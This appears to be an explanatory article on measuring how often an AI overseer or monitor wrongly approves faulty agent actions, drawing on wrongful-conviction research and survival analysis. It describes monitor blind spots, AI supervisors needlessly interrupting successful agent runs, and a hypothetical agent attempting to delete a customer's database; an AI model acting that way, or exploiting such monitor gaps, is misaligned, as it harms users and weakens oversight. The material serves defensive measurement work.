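# Estimating an AI overseer's error rate when mistakes surface rarely and late

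## What an overseer's error rate is and why counting surfaced mistakes understates it

Oversight of an AI system means that a separate person or system judges what it does. The overseer may be a person who reads an AI agent's change to a program before the change takes effect (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions). It may also be a second model that watches the agent work, or a pipeline in which a model screens everything and passes the doubtful cases to people. The overseer either approves each action, which lets it through, or flags it, which stops it or sends it for review.

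An overseer can wrongly approve a faulty action, or raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable one. Operators mostly want to know how often approvals are wrong, because they act on approvals, for example by deploying code or sending a payment. But a wrong approval looks exactly like a right one when the overseer gives it. Some wrong approvals come to light later, when a user complains or something breaks. Counting only those and dividing by the number of approvals understates the error rate, often by a large factor. Legal scholars have faced the same problem in estimating how often courts convict innocent people.

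### Several error rates for one overseer

Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that someone knows the truth about every action. An AI system takes 10,400 actions, 500 of them faulty, and the overseer sorts them like this:

| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,900 | 10,400 |

Three different rates come out of this one table:

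- error share of approvals = wrong approvals ÷ all approvals = 200 / 10,000 = 2%
- miss rate = wrong approvals ÷ all faulty actions = 200 / 500 = 40%
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all acceptable actions = 100 / 9,900 ≈ 1%

Many authors report the true positive rate, or catch rate (60% here), which is one minus the miss rate. Others report precision, the fraction of flags that are right (75% here). The other 25% of flags are false alarms. That figure is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate of 1%, which has a far larger denominator.

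An error share of 2% sounds like the work of a careful overseer, yet this one lets through two of every five faulty actions. The two figures are compatible because faulty actions are rare to begin with. An overseer that approved all 10,400 actions unread would have an error share of only 4.8%. Write π for the fraction of actions that are faulty, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

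error share = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose faulty actions become ten times rarer, 50 in 10,400, while m and f stay the same. The error share drops to about 0.2%, but the miss rate is still 40%. An operator who tracked only the error share would credit the overseer for an improvement in the AI system.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), which studies how to choose which AI decisions to audit, uses both denominators. Its main measure divides the errors that escape audit by all the errors the model made. An alternative, the total error rate, divides the same errors by all rounds of decisions. If the model already errs less often than the target rate, the total error rate will be below the target no matter how many errors the audits catch. An operator of the invented system who promised to keep undetected errors under 5% of all actions could therefore keep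 that promise without an overseer.

Because faults are rare, tests of monitors can set the proportion of faulty samples in advance. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested monitors of AI agents, on each benchmark, with 50 samples that warranted an alert to the user and 50 that did not. It reported both catch rate and false-alarm rate, since a monitor can reduce its false alarms simply by flagging less. If the samples resemble live traffic, both rates carry over to it from an even split, but the error share does not. On 50 faulty and 50 acceptable samples, the invented overseer would approve 20 of the faulty ones and nearly all of the acceptable ones, an error share of about 29%, compared with 2% in use.

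### The raw count

In practice nobody has that table. An operator has a log of wrong approvals that have surfaced, meaning that someone later discovered them, through one detection channel or another: a user's report, a failure in use, an audit, a second monitor. Suppose that 60 of the 200 wrong approvals have surfaced so far. Dividing by 10,000 approvals gives 0.6%. So long as each surfaced mistake is a real one, that figure is a floor under the error share, but it is less than a third of the true value. What the operator has computed is a product:

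surfaced mistakes ÷ approvals = error share × fraction of wrong approvals surfaced so far

0.6% = 2% × 30%

The operator cannot separate the two factors using the log alone. An error share of 0.6% with every mistake found would produce the same log as an error share of 6% with one mistake in ten found. The share of mistakes found may never reach 100%, even if the operator keeps watching, because it cannot exceed the surfacing probability, the chance that anyone ever discovers a given wrong approval.

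The miss rate is understated in the same way. If reviewers have confirmed the overseer's 300 correct catches, the operator knows of 360 faulty actions, 60 of which got through. The miss rate then appears to be about 17%, when it is actually 40%. Real operators face this problem. OpenAI, for example, has said that it cannot yet measure its monitor's misses with confidence.

The gap matters because the error share determines how far an approval can be trusted. An action picked at random has a 4.8% chance of being faulty before the overseer reviews it and a 2% chance once the overseer has approved it, so approval cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.4. Someone who trusted the raw count would put the error share at 0.6% and think the factor was eight. The misjudgement grows when work depends on many approvals. If a task needs 100 approved actions and mistakes fall independently, the chance that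 all 100 are sound is about 13% at an error share of 2%, whereas it would be 55% at 0.6%.

A well-known example of the same division comes from law. In 2006 Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know* (Gross, 2017) traces the figure to a published list of 340 exonerations (official decisions that clear a convicted person), divided by an estimate of all felony convictions in the same years. Murder and rape cases made up 96% of the list but less than 2% of the convictions. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) conservatively estimates an error rate of 4.1% for death sentences, where the search for mistakes is most thorough.

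### How convictions correspond to approvals

The methods that legal scholars have used carry over to AI oversight once each term has its counterpart:

| Criminal courts | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Innocent defendant | Faulty action |
| Conviction | Approval |
| False conviction | Wrong approval |
| Acquittal | Flag |
| Wrong acquittal | False alarm |
| Exoneration | Surfacing of a wrong approval |
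| Post-conviction review | Scrutiny: effort spent looking for mistakes after the decision |
| Fraction of convictions that are false | Error share of approvals |
| Fraction of innocent defendants whom courts convict | Miss rate |

In this comparison, approving an action corresponds to convicting a defendant, even though a conviction punishes and an approval lets the action proceed. Each is the more common verdict, and each closes the matter unless someone reopens it. A faulty action corresponds to an innocent defendant because approving the one and convicting the other are both mistakes. Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, cites a count of fifty to seventy convictions for every acquittal in US federal courts. The invented overseer gives 25 approvals for every flag.

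### Partial, delayed and selective evidence

Surfaced mistakes are poor evidence for three separate reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

The evidence is partial, first, because nobody reviews most decisions. About 95% of felony convictions in the United States rest on guilty pleas, entered in routine proceedings where no one presents evidence. Gross and colleagues point out that few of these convictions are ever reviewed. The help that exists goes to the most serious cases. According to Gross, the Center on Wrongful Convictions tells prisoners that it cannot help them unless they have at least ten years left to serve.

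A mistake can also go uncounted because someone finds it but nobody records it. A Detroit court convicted Rayshard Futrell of murder in 2009. He went free within a year, after an appellate lawyer found a surveillance video, but no newspaper reported it. The National Registry of Exonerations lists the case only because its compilers happened to know the lawyers. The registry added 1,027 exonerations between its first report in 2012 and October 2016, and 428 of them had already happened when that report came out. An operator's log will also miss a mistake if an engineer reverses an agent's bad change without filing a report.

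Partial evidence alone would be a small problem. If someone examined a random tenth of all approvals and found every mistake among them, multiplying the number found by ten would give a fair estimate of the total.

Mistakes also surface late. In the data of Gross and colleagues, death-row exonerations since 1973 came between 1 and 33 years after conviction, with an average of 10.1 years. The 147 people exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to wrongful imprisonment, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). So a count made today misses recent mistakes that have not had time to surface, and treats those decisions as correct.

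Delays are shorter with AI systems, but still long enough to mislead. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic observer that looks for silent failures in a working agent system. People had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice the system's past incidents. In twelve days of live operation, the observer raised no flags, and people caught no failure that it had missed. With no flags, precision was undefined (zero divided by zero), so the paper reports none. Twelve days is also too short to rule out misses, since people have needed up to 60 days to notice a failure. If delay were the only problem, the operator could wait for the mistakes to surface, but by then the operator may have replaced the overseer.

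The mistakes that surface also differ from the ones that do not. Gross compared known exonerations with convictions for several crimes. Relative to a rate of 1 for robbery, the rate was about 8.5 for rape, 37 for murder without a death sentence, and 210 for death sentences. Gross allows that murder convictions may well be more prone to error than robbery convictions, but not by a factor of 10 or 30, let alone 210. Most of the difference must lie in how mistakes come to light.

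Rape and robbery are the best crimes to compare, because in both the attacker is often a stranger and the victim may identify the wrong person. Robberies are usually quicker and involve less physical contact, so one would expect more misidentifications. Robbery convictions also outnumber rape convictions by more than three to one, yet the registry held only 100 robbery exonerations, against 259 for rape. The reason is DNA, which figured in 88% of the rape exonerations that involved a mistaken identification, but in only 14% of the corresponding robbery exonerations. Gross estimates that if DNA identified robbers as well as it identifies rapists, there might have been more than 800 robbery exonerations.

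The surfaced cases therefore give a skewed picture of what goes wrong, as well as too low a count of how often it does. Gross and O'Brien (2008) call exonerations "uncommon, unpredictable, and unrepresentative" in *Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction*. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Gross infers that the typical false conviction probably results from an inconspicuous mistake in an ordinary investigation, unlike the dramatic cases that people read about.

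An AI operator's log can be skewed in the same way. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains within the hour. If it copies a wrong figure into a report that nobody rereads, nobody complains. An operator who learns only from the log will train the overseer to watch for deletions.

Selectivity can also make the count jump for reasons unrelated to the error rate. In Harris County, Texas, a unit in the prosecutor's office discovered that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory reported that they had carried no illegal drug. Nearly 200 defendants cleared their names over four years, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. The count rose because somebody checked pleas against laboratory results, so the rise is not evidence that convictions in the county had become less reliable.

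The mistakes that surface are a selective sample of the overseer's mistakes, and waiting for more to surface or multiplying the count doesn't correct for that. Waiting adds more mistakes of the kinds that surface anyway, and multiplying assumes that the hidden mistakes resemble the surfaced ones.

### Limits of the comparison

Courts sometimes learn that they convicted an innocent person, but Findley writes that there are virtually no cases in which new evidence has later proved an acquitted person guilty. One obstacle to discovering such errors is the constitutional rule against double jeopardy, which bars a second trial for the same offence after an acquittal. Findley also considers it unclear what a wrong acquittal is, since a jury may acquit to rebuke a prosecutor or because it thinks the law unjust.

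An overseer's false alarms are much easier to find than its wrong approvals, at least where a reviewer settles each flag. The false-alarm rate is then the only rate that hidden mistakes barely affect. An operator who assumed all 10,000 approvals were correct would compute 100 / 10,100 instead of 100 / 9,900, and would get about 1% either way. But if a flag stops the action and nobody reviews it, false alarms are as hard to find as wrong approvals.

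A second difference from juries is that a model can judge the same case many times with no memory of earlier rounds, and researchers can give several models the same case. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gave several AI supervisors the same 87 agent runs. Of the 25 runs that would have succeeded without help, GPT-6 Luna interrupted 8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash interrupted 2. Such comparisons show how overseers differ, and repeated trials show how consistent each one is. Neither method establishes whether a judgment is correct, because a model with a blind spot may approve the same faulty action every time.

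An AI overseer may also make many more decisions. Gross and colleagues studied 7,482 American death sentences from a 32-year period, 117 of which ended in exoneration. A busy AI system could go through 7,482 approvals in a day. With that many, an operator can draw 500 at random and pay to have each one carefully reviewed. Researchers who study false convictions mostly lack this option. Gross remarks that a random sample of prisoners can be tested for HIV, but that there is no such test for innocence. A sample of 500 from the invented overseer's approvals would contain about ten wrong ones, and the reviewers would still have to recognise them.

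## Choosing which decisions to follow and what counts as a mistake

To measure an overseer's error share, an operator first has to choose a set of decisions and then count only the mistakes among them. The best-known estimate of how often American courts convict innocent people breaks this rule. Later scholarly estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, largely because they use different sets of cases and different ways of filling gaps in the data.

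### Where the 0.027% figure goes wrong

The figure that Justice Scalia quoted came from Joshua Marquis, an elected prosecutor in Oregon, who had published it in a newspaper opinion piece. Zalman and Norris (2021), in *Measuring Innocence*, a review of the published estimates, retrace the arithmetic. Marquis took a list of 340 exonerations from 1989 through 2003, raised the number to 4,000 innocent prisoners, and divided by the 15 million felony convictions of the same years:

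4,000 / 15,000,000 = 0.027%

Murders and rapes, as noted earlier, were 96% of the list but less than 2% of the convictions. Applying Marquis's seemingly generous increase (from 340 to 4,000) to each group separately gives about 3,840 innocent people among at most 300,000 murder and rape convictions, or 1.3%. The other 14.7 million convictions would include 160 innocent people, or 0.001%. The overall rate of 0.027% describes neither group, and the 0.001% mostly reflects how seldom mistakes in those other convictions surface.

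The numerator and denominator also cover different dates. Because the delay averages about ten years, many people on the list must have been convicted before 1989 and so appear only in the numerator, while most innocent people convicted in 2002 appear only in the denominator.

An operator makes the same error by dividing this month's incident reports by this month's approvals. If approvals doubled this month and mistakes take a month to surface, the ratio is half what it should be, even though the overseer has not changed.

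### A narrow cohort and an old one

A cohort, a defined set of decisions followed from the day each was made, avoids this. In *Innocents Convicted*, Risinger (2007) answered Scalia and Marquis with a very narrow cohort, death sentences for rape-murder from 1982 through 1989. DNA testing became available after these trials and could show, years later, whether the convicted man was the attacker.

Risinger had to estimate how many such cases there were. Rape-murders made up 21.45% of a sample of death sentences, so he estimated that they accounted for 479 of the period's 2,235. He removed a third of these, leaving 319, because the Innocence Project, which seeks DNA tests for prisoners, had found no usable DNA in about a third of its cases. DNA had cleared eleven defendants in the cohort, which he counted as 10.5 to allow for the chance that a DNA exoneration was wrong. The result was 10.5 /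 319, or 3.3%.

Risinger's cut from 479 convictions to 319 is worth copying. Risinger could count a conviction as a mistake only if there was DNA to test, so convictions without DNA did not belong in the denominator. Including them would have treated 160 untestable convictions as correct and given an error rate of 2.2%. Similarly, an operator who learns of mistakes only from user complaints needs a separate error estimate for approvals of background jobs that no user sees.

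Risinger's figure rests on only eleven cases, and Gross and O'Brien calculate a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 5.3% for it. Their own study used all death sentences, which gave them more cases. American courts passed 7,534 death sentences from 1973 through 2004, and 111 of those defendants, or 1.5%, had been exonerated by the end of 2004. Delay is a problem again here, because the total includes people sentenced only months earlier.

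Of the 111 exonerations, 106 had come within 20 years of conviction. Gross and O'Brien therefore looked at the 2,394 death sentences from 1973 through 1984, all about 20 years old or older. Of these, 54 had ended in exoneration, or 2.3%, with an interval of 1.7% to 2.9%. Moving the cut-off to 1989 gave 86 exonerations out of 3,792 sentences, also 2.3%, which suggests that most of the discoveries had already happened.

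The 20-year rule is slightly optimistic. Someone sentenced in 1995 could be among the 111 only if cleared within nine years, so the list over-represents quick discoveries. Gross and colleagues later used survival analysis, which can include recent sentences instead of discarding them.

Neither rate carries over to ordinary crimes. Gross and O'Brien calculate that if better review alone explained the high exoneration rate on death row, the same care applied to all prison sentences would have produced about 87,000 further exonerations from 1989 through 2003, when the actual number was 266. They find that hard to believe and conclude that capital cases probably also contain more errors than other cases.

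Another drawback of old cohorts is that an error rate estimated from the courts of the 1980s may not apply to today's. In *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* (2018), Cassell reviewed Risinger's eleven cases and argued that none would end in conviction today, because police would test the DNA before charging anyone. Gross and O'Brien accept that their 2.3% applies to later sentences only if the system has not changed greatly. How much it has changed is disputed, since most cases leave no DNA to test.

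Overseers change much faster than courts, so by the time most mistakes in a cohort have surfaced, the operator may be running a different model. Unlike a court, the operator can run the new version on the old cohort's actions and see how many of the known mistakes it flags. Cassell did this as a thought experiment. The test shows which old mistakes would disappear, but not how many new ones the new version makes, because those have not surfaced yet.

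### Estimates for a whole system

Thomas, in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* (2018), tried to estimate the wrongful conviction rate for all felony prisoners in North Carolina, using records from the state's Innocence Inquiry Commission, which investigates prisoners' claims of innocence. From 2007 through 2016, the commission closed 1,946 claims, and its process exonerated ten of the roughly 160,000 felons who spent time in the state's prisons.

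These numbers give a floor and a ceiling. If the commission found every innocent prisoner, the rate was 10 / 160,000, or 0.006%. If every claimant was innocent and every innocent prisoner filed a claim, it was 1.2%. To narrow the range, Thomas made three adjustments:

- He dropped the 23% of claims that were procedural or did not assert complete innocence, which left about 1,500.
- He assumed that a quarter of the rest were true, or 375. The Innocence Project's DNA results pointed to 40%, and a rough estimate by the director of a similar project in Ohio pointed to 10%.
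- He assumed that 90% of innocent prisoners had filed, which raised the total to 417.

Dividing 417 by 160,000 gives 0.26%. Thomas admits he is "shooting in the dark" about the share of claims that are true, and gives a range from half to double his result.

In *Jurisdiction-Specific Wrongful Conviction Rate Estimates* (2018), Cassell reworked the same claims and got 0.045%. He preferred the Ohio figure of 10%, gave less weight to abandoned claims, and arrived at 147 innocent people. He also doubled the denominator to 320,000, because felons who never went to prison may file claims too. His main objection is that Thomas turned ten proven cases into 417, so more than 95% of the innocent people in that estimate are assumed. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Cassell's estimate, where 137 of the 147 are assumed.

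Exoneration records can help with the dispute over the denominator. Thomas found 26 North Carolina exonerations in the National Registry that began with a claim in the same ten years, and all involved people who had been in prison. Felons outside prison were allowed to file but apparently hardly ever did, so including them in the denominator mostly adds people for whom the question of innocence would never have come up.

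The share of true claims is harder to determine. An operator who relies on user complaints also has to work out what share of them are true, but can have someone investigate a random sample.

Cassell's national estimate for violent crimes starts from 5%, a figure Risinger considered a generous maximum for capital rape-murders, rather than from a count. Cassell subtracts the 3.3% that DNA testing would now prevent and rounds the remaining 1.7% up to 2%. He then divides by four, because he judges that no more than a quarter of violent-crime cases leave real doubt about who did it. (In a bar fight, for example, everyone may agree on who threw the punches.) This gives an error rate of 0.5% at trial.

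Since only about 5% of convictions follow a trial, Cassell also needs a rate for guilty pleas. Pleas accounted for 17% of the National Registry's exonerations. Cassell raises this to 20% in case false pleas are under-represented, which means one false plea for every four false convictions at trial:

overall rate = 5% × 0.5% × (1 + 20/80) ≈ 0.031%

Thomas objects that such inputs are "plucked from the air". A more specific problem is that the plea ratio comes from mistakes that surfaced, and rounding 17% up to 20% does little to correct for this. If a false plea is ten times less likely to surface than a false conviction at trial, the ratio becomes 200/80 and the overall rate 0.09%, nearly three times as high.

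| Estimate | Mistakes | Decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marquis, quoted by Scalia | 4,000, raised from 340 exonerations | 15 million felony convictions, 1989–2003 | 0.027% |
| Risinger | 10.5 DNA exonerations | 319 death sentences for rape-murder, 1982–1989 | 3.3% |
| Gross and O'Brien | 54 exonerations by 2004 | 2,394 death sentences, 1973–1984 | 2.3% |
| Thomas | 417, estimated from claims | 160,000 North Carolina prisoners, 2007–2016 | 0.26% |
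| Cassell, North Carolina | 147, estimated from the same claims | 320,000 felony convictions | 0.045% |
| Cassell, national | No direct count | Violent-crime convictions | 0.031% |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to. Thomas shows how his 0.26% could fit with Risinger's 3.3%. If about 150,000 of the North Carolina prisoners had pleaded guilty and 10,000 had gone to trial, and 0.05% of the pleas were false, then false pleas would account for about 74 of the 417 innocent prisoners. The other 343 would have been convicted at trial, which gives an error rate at trial of 3.4%.

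An overseer's overall error rate can hide the same kind of difference. A rate of 0.26% across all approvals is not reassuring if most of the mistakes are among the few hundred approvals that moved money.

### Official findings as a stand-in for mistakes

Exoneration is an imperfect measure of innocence. Gross and O'Brien count a pardon, dismissal or acquittal as an exoneration if it rests on new evidence of innocence. They think it very likely that some of the people they count took part in the crime. They also leave out several prisoners who had strong evidence of innocence but got out only by pleading guilty to a lesser charge. And they miss every innocent person who was never cleared, so they call 2.3% a conservative estimate.

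Cassell thinks the lists of exonerations are too loose. For example, the list of death-row exonerations that these studies draw on includes Robert Cox, whose conviction a Florida court overturned for lack of evidence while agreeing that there was a "strong suspicion" of his guilt. In his home state of Utah, Cassell counts about seven proven wrongful convictions over some thirty years and another eight or so that are only alleged, so including the alleged ones roughly doubles the count.

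Zalman and Norris describe a study by Benson and colleagues of 1,071 people sentenced to death in Texas. The study classed 34 as wrongful convictions in a broad sense, 12 of those as exonerated, and 10 as actually innocent. The error rate for this single cohort is therefore 3.2%, 1.1% or 0.9%, depending on the definition.

Whole registries differ in the same way. The National Registry of Exonerations held 2,768 cases on 11 April 2021 and had been growing by about 200 a year. Another list, with less strict checks, held 5,253 cases for 1989 through 2020. Anyone reporting a rate based on either list should therefore name the list and the date of the count.

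Operators have their own stand-ins for mistakes, such as complaints, incident tickets and reversed changes. These can mislead too. For example, an engineer may reverse a good change because a customer changed their mind.

Some cases are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. The Harris County drug defendants count as exonerated under the National Registry's rules, but Cassell argues that many of them were guilty of an attempt because they had tried to buy drugs and been cheated. Similarly, an overseer might approve an agent's attempt to delete a customer's database, which then fails only because the agent lacks permission. The operator should decide in advance whether such an approval counts as a mistake.

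### What to record about each decision

The first step is to write down what counts as a fault, and who decides in doubtful cases, before looking at any outcomes, because a company that measures its own overseer has a stake in the answer. Zalman and Norris describe a similar problem in estimates of the wrongful conviction rate. Studies that used well-defined sets of cases had authors who were neutral or sympathetic towards efforts to free innocent prisoners, and their estimates ran from 1.4% to 15%. The broader estimates came from more sceptical authors and were mostly below 1%. The difference in method explains part of this gap, but missing data also left room for judgement.

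The next step is to define the cohort of decisions to follow, such as every code change the overseer approved in March. A decision stays in the cohort whatever happens to it later. Different kinds of action should be kept separate, since their error rates may differ as much as those of guilty pleas and trial convictions.

Each decision then needs an identifier, so that a mistake can be traced back to the approval that let it through. Without one, the operator has two unconnected totals, as Marquis did. The record should also hold:

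- The date of the decision. Without it, nobody can tell how long a mistake has had to surface. Tony Poveda, whose study of New York murder convictions Zalman and Norris review, had to work around this. He used a typical delay to infer that people released in 1995 had entered prison in 1992, and took that year's 357 murder cases as his denominator.
- The overseer's version, including its instructions and the threshold at which it flags. Without this, an old model's mistakes count against its replacement. The version of the AI system under review belongs here too, because the error share falls when that system makes fewer faults.
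- The channels that could reveal a fault, such as a user who sees the result or a test that runs on it. Without this, the operator can't make Risinger's cut, and approvals that nobody could have found wrong pass for correct ones.
- The date of any discovery and every channel that made it. Without the date, there is no way to know whether a cohort is old enough. Without the channel, a rise in mistakes looks the same as the arrival of a better check. Recording only the first channel would also rule out estimates based on the overlap between channels.
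- The date when observation ended, and why. A customer may leave, or the logs may be deleted. This is called censoring, and without the date a decision that nobody is watching any more looks like one that has stood up for years.

Suppose the invented overseer's 10,000 approvals came from two versions. The old version gave 6,000 from January through June, and the new one gave 4,000 from July through October. By the end of October, 60 mistakes have surfaced, 49 from the old version and 11 from the new. Those are 0.82% and 0.28% of each version's approvals, so the new version appears to make mistakes about a third as often.

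But the new version's approvals have had less time for mistakes to surface. To compare the versions fairly, the operator can include only approvals that are at least 60 days old and count only mistakes that surfaced within 60 days of approval. This leaves 18 mistakes in 6,000 approvals for the old version and 6 in 2,000 for the new one, or 0.3% each. Six mistakes are too few for a firm conclusion, but the new version no longer appears better. To make this comparison, the operator needs a record of when each decision was approved, which version approved it, and when any mistake surfaced.

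The operator should record all of this for every decision at the time, not reconstruct it later for the ones that went wrong. Gross and O'Brien compared prisoners who were executed with prisoners who were exonerated, and found reports of mental illness for 22% of the first group and 8% of the second. They don't believe this reflects a real difference, because the law forbids executing the insane, which gave lawyers a strong reason to look for such evidence when an execution was near. An operator who investigates only failed approvals will likewise find details in them that nobody looked for in the others.

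It also helps to keep each action and whatever the overseer saw when judging it. Most rape convictions in the United States leave almost no records, sometimes just one police report, so researchers can't compare them with the known mistakes. Virginia could re-test hundreds of old cases because one laboratory analyst, unlike her colleagues, had kept the biological evidence.

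## Correcting for late discovery with survival analysis

Comparing the two versions of the invented overseer at 60 days was fair, but it left out half of the new version's 4,000 approvals because they were too recent, and it used only 24 of the 60 mistakes that had surfaced. Gross and O'Brien's estimate of 2.3% likewise left out more than 5,000 death sentences. Survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for studying how long something takes to happen, uses every decision for as long as anyone was watching it. Medical researchers mostly use it to study the time from a diagnosis or treatment to a patient's death. Gross and colleagues used it to reach their figure of 4.1% for death sentences.

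### Time to discovery, hazard and censoring

For an overseer, survival time runs from when it approves an action to when someone discovers that the approval was wrong. An approval "survives" as long as nobody has found it wrong, whether or not it was right.

The operator needs a rule for dating discoveries. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which describes a project to write a mathematical proof in a form a computer can check, dates each discovery by the first issue, review comment or failed check in the project's records. One defect went unnoticed for 29 days. An automated reviewer noted the risk in another on the day it appeared, but the change went in anyway. Dating discoveries by the repair would combine the time taken to notice a mistake with the time taken to fix it.

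The hazard is the chance that an approval is found to be wrong during a given period, among those still under observation and unchallenged when the period began. If n such approvals remain at the start of a quarter and d of them are found to be wrong during it, the hazard for that quarter is d/n. Because nobody can tell right and wrong approvals apart, n includes both, so the hazard is lower than the chance that a wrong approval surfaces that quarter. If 5% of the n approvals were wrong, a hazard of 1% would mean that a wrong approval had a 20% chance of surfacing.

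An approval is censored if observation ends before any mistake surfaces, but it still carries information. If a customer leaves after seven months, the operator knows that the customer's approvals went unchallenged for that long, so they count toward n during those months but not afterwards.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator combines the hazards. It gives S(t), the share of approvals that nobody would have found wrong by time t if all of them had stayed under observation:

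S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all discovery times up to t

The cumulative discovery rate is 1 − S(t). *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) illustrates how to calculate S(t) with 100 breast cancer patients, of whom five die at the end of the first year and ten more at the end of the second. The chance of surviving both years is 95/100 × 85/95, or 85%. The multiplication becomes useful when some patients leave the study between the two dates. Here nobody leaves, so counting the 85 survivors gives the same answer.

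### A worked example over four quarters

In this example, we follow 1,000 approvals by another invented overseer, each for up to four quarters from its approval date. At the end of each quarter, some approvals leave observation for reasons other than a discovery, for example because they are too recent to have reached the next quarter or because someone deleted the code.

| Quarter | Under observation at start | Discoveries | Hazard | Cumulative rate | Other exits at end |
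|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 194 |
| 2 | 800 | 8 | 1.00% | 1.59% | 192 |
| 3 | 600 | 6 | 1.00% | 2.58% | 194 |
| 4 | 400 | 2 | 0.50% | 3.07% | 398, when the study ends |

The last cumulative rate comes from

1 − (0.994 × 0.990 × 0.990 × 0.995) = 3.07%

The raw rate is 22 discoveries in 1,000 approvals, or 2.2%. This is too low because it counts the 580 approvals that left observation early as if they had gone the full year without a discovered mistake. Dropping those 580 leaves 22 discoveries among 420 approvals, or 5.2%, which is too high because it keeps every early discovery but discards many of the approvals that were under observation at the same time.

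The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the approvals that left would have had the same later hazards as those that stayed. Under that assumption, the 194 that left after the first quarter would have produced about 4.8 further discoveries, the next 192 about 2.9, and the last 194 about 1.0. Adding these 8.7 discoveries to the 22 actual ones gives 30.7 per 1,000.

With so few discoveries, chance matters a good deal. The usual standard error, known as Greenwood's formula, is

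S(t) × √[sum of d / (n(n − d))]

The standard error here is 0.67 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 4.4%. The later part of the curve is the least certain because fewer approvals remain under observation. One discovery in the first quarter raises the cumulative rate by 0.10 points, while one in the fourth raises it by 0.24. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends printing the number still under observation and the number censored beneath every Kaplan-Meier curve.

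### Death row and the threat of execution

Gross and colleagues faced the same problem, with delays measured in decades. They took a federal record of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from January 1973 through December 2004, and compared it with a list of exonerations kept by the Death Penalty Information Center (DPIC). The federal record also includes when and why each person left death row.

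| Status at the end of 2004 | People | Share | Mean years on death row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% | 10.5 |
| Off death row but still in prison | 2,675 | 35.8% | 5.4 |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% | 10.7 |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% | 7.7 |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% | 6.7 |

The 1.6% is a raw rate, and including recent sentences lowers it just as it did the 2.2% above. It is also too low because most people sentenced to death eventually leave death row for an ordinary prison, usually when a court overturns the sentence, and after that hardly anyone looks for mistakes in their cases.

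Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. Their lawyers pursue any plausible claim of innocence, and judges and governors are more willing to grant one when refusing could mean executing an innocent person. When a court reduces a sentence to life imprisonment, the prisoner loses most of this attention.

To measure the effect, Gross and colleagues counted an exoneration as happening under threat of execution if it resulted from legal proceedings begun while the prisoner was under sentence of death, even if the proceedings ended later. John Thompson, whom a Louisiana court sentenced to death in 1985, asked for a new trial in 2001 and got only a reduction to life imprisonment. He appealed and won an acquittal in 2003. His exoneration counts as under threat because he began the proceedings that freed him while on death row. By this rule, 107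 of the 117 exonerations happened under threat. The other ten are 8.5%, although more than a third of all the defendants had moved to ordinary prisons.

### The Cox model

That contrast is suggestive, but it ignores time. A prisoner who left death row last year has had little chance to win exoneration outside it. The comparison should be between prisoners at the same distance from conviction, some on death row and some off it. Cox regression, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972, makes comparisons of this kind. Its equation is

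h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that may rise and fall over time in any way, and each x is a characteristic that multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. That factor, exp(b), is the hazard ratio.

*Methods to Analyze Time-to-Event Data* (Abd ElHafeez, D'Arrigo and colleagues, 2021) shows why a ratio of rates can differ from a ratio of totals. In its example, one of five patients in each of two groups dies within a year, so the risk is 20% in both. But one death comes after six months and the other after twelve. The groups contribute 4 and 4.5 patient-years of observation, so their death rates are 0.25 and 0.22 per patient-year.

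In the death-row study, x is 0 while a prisoner faces execution and becomes 1 when the threat ends. Someone who spent five years on death row and fifteen in an ordinary prison therefore contributes five years at x = 0 and fifteen at x = 1. Classifying prisoners by where they ended up would have wrongly counted the first five years as x = 1.

Gross and colleagues found that prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those still under threat (hazard ratio 0.131, 95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.266).

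The ratio does not isolate the effect of scrutiny, because the two groups may contain different shares of innocent people. If courts tend to take prisoners off death row when their guilt is in doubt, the group off death row has a larger share of innocent people, and losing scrutiny must cut each innocent prisoner's chance of exoneration by more than a factor of eight. On the other hand, prisoners with easily proved claims may be exonerated before they would otherwise leave death row, so the cases of those who do leave would be harder to prove.

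The Cox model also requires the hazard ratio to stay constant over time, which could easily fail when an operator compares two overseers. Suppose one misses crashes, which users report within days, and the other misses wrong figures, which surface at the annual audit. The first would look worse for months and then better. A single hazard ratio would average the two periods and describe neither accurately, so the operator should report the cumulative rates at several dates instead.

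### The estimate of 4.1%

The Cox result justified treating removal from death row as censoring. Gross and colleagues followed each prisoner only while the threat of execution lasted, and counted only the 107 exonerations where the process leading to exoneration began during that time. The number of prisoners under observation therefore fell from 7,482 at conviction to zero at 30.7 years. The researchers dated each exoneration by the prisoner's removal from death row, the last day on which that process could have begun under threat of execution.

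The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 4.1% at 21.4 years after conviction, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The related Fleming-Harrington estimator gave nearly the same result.

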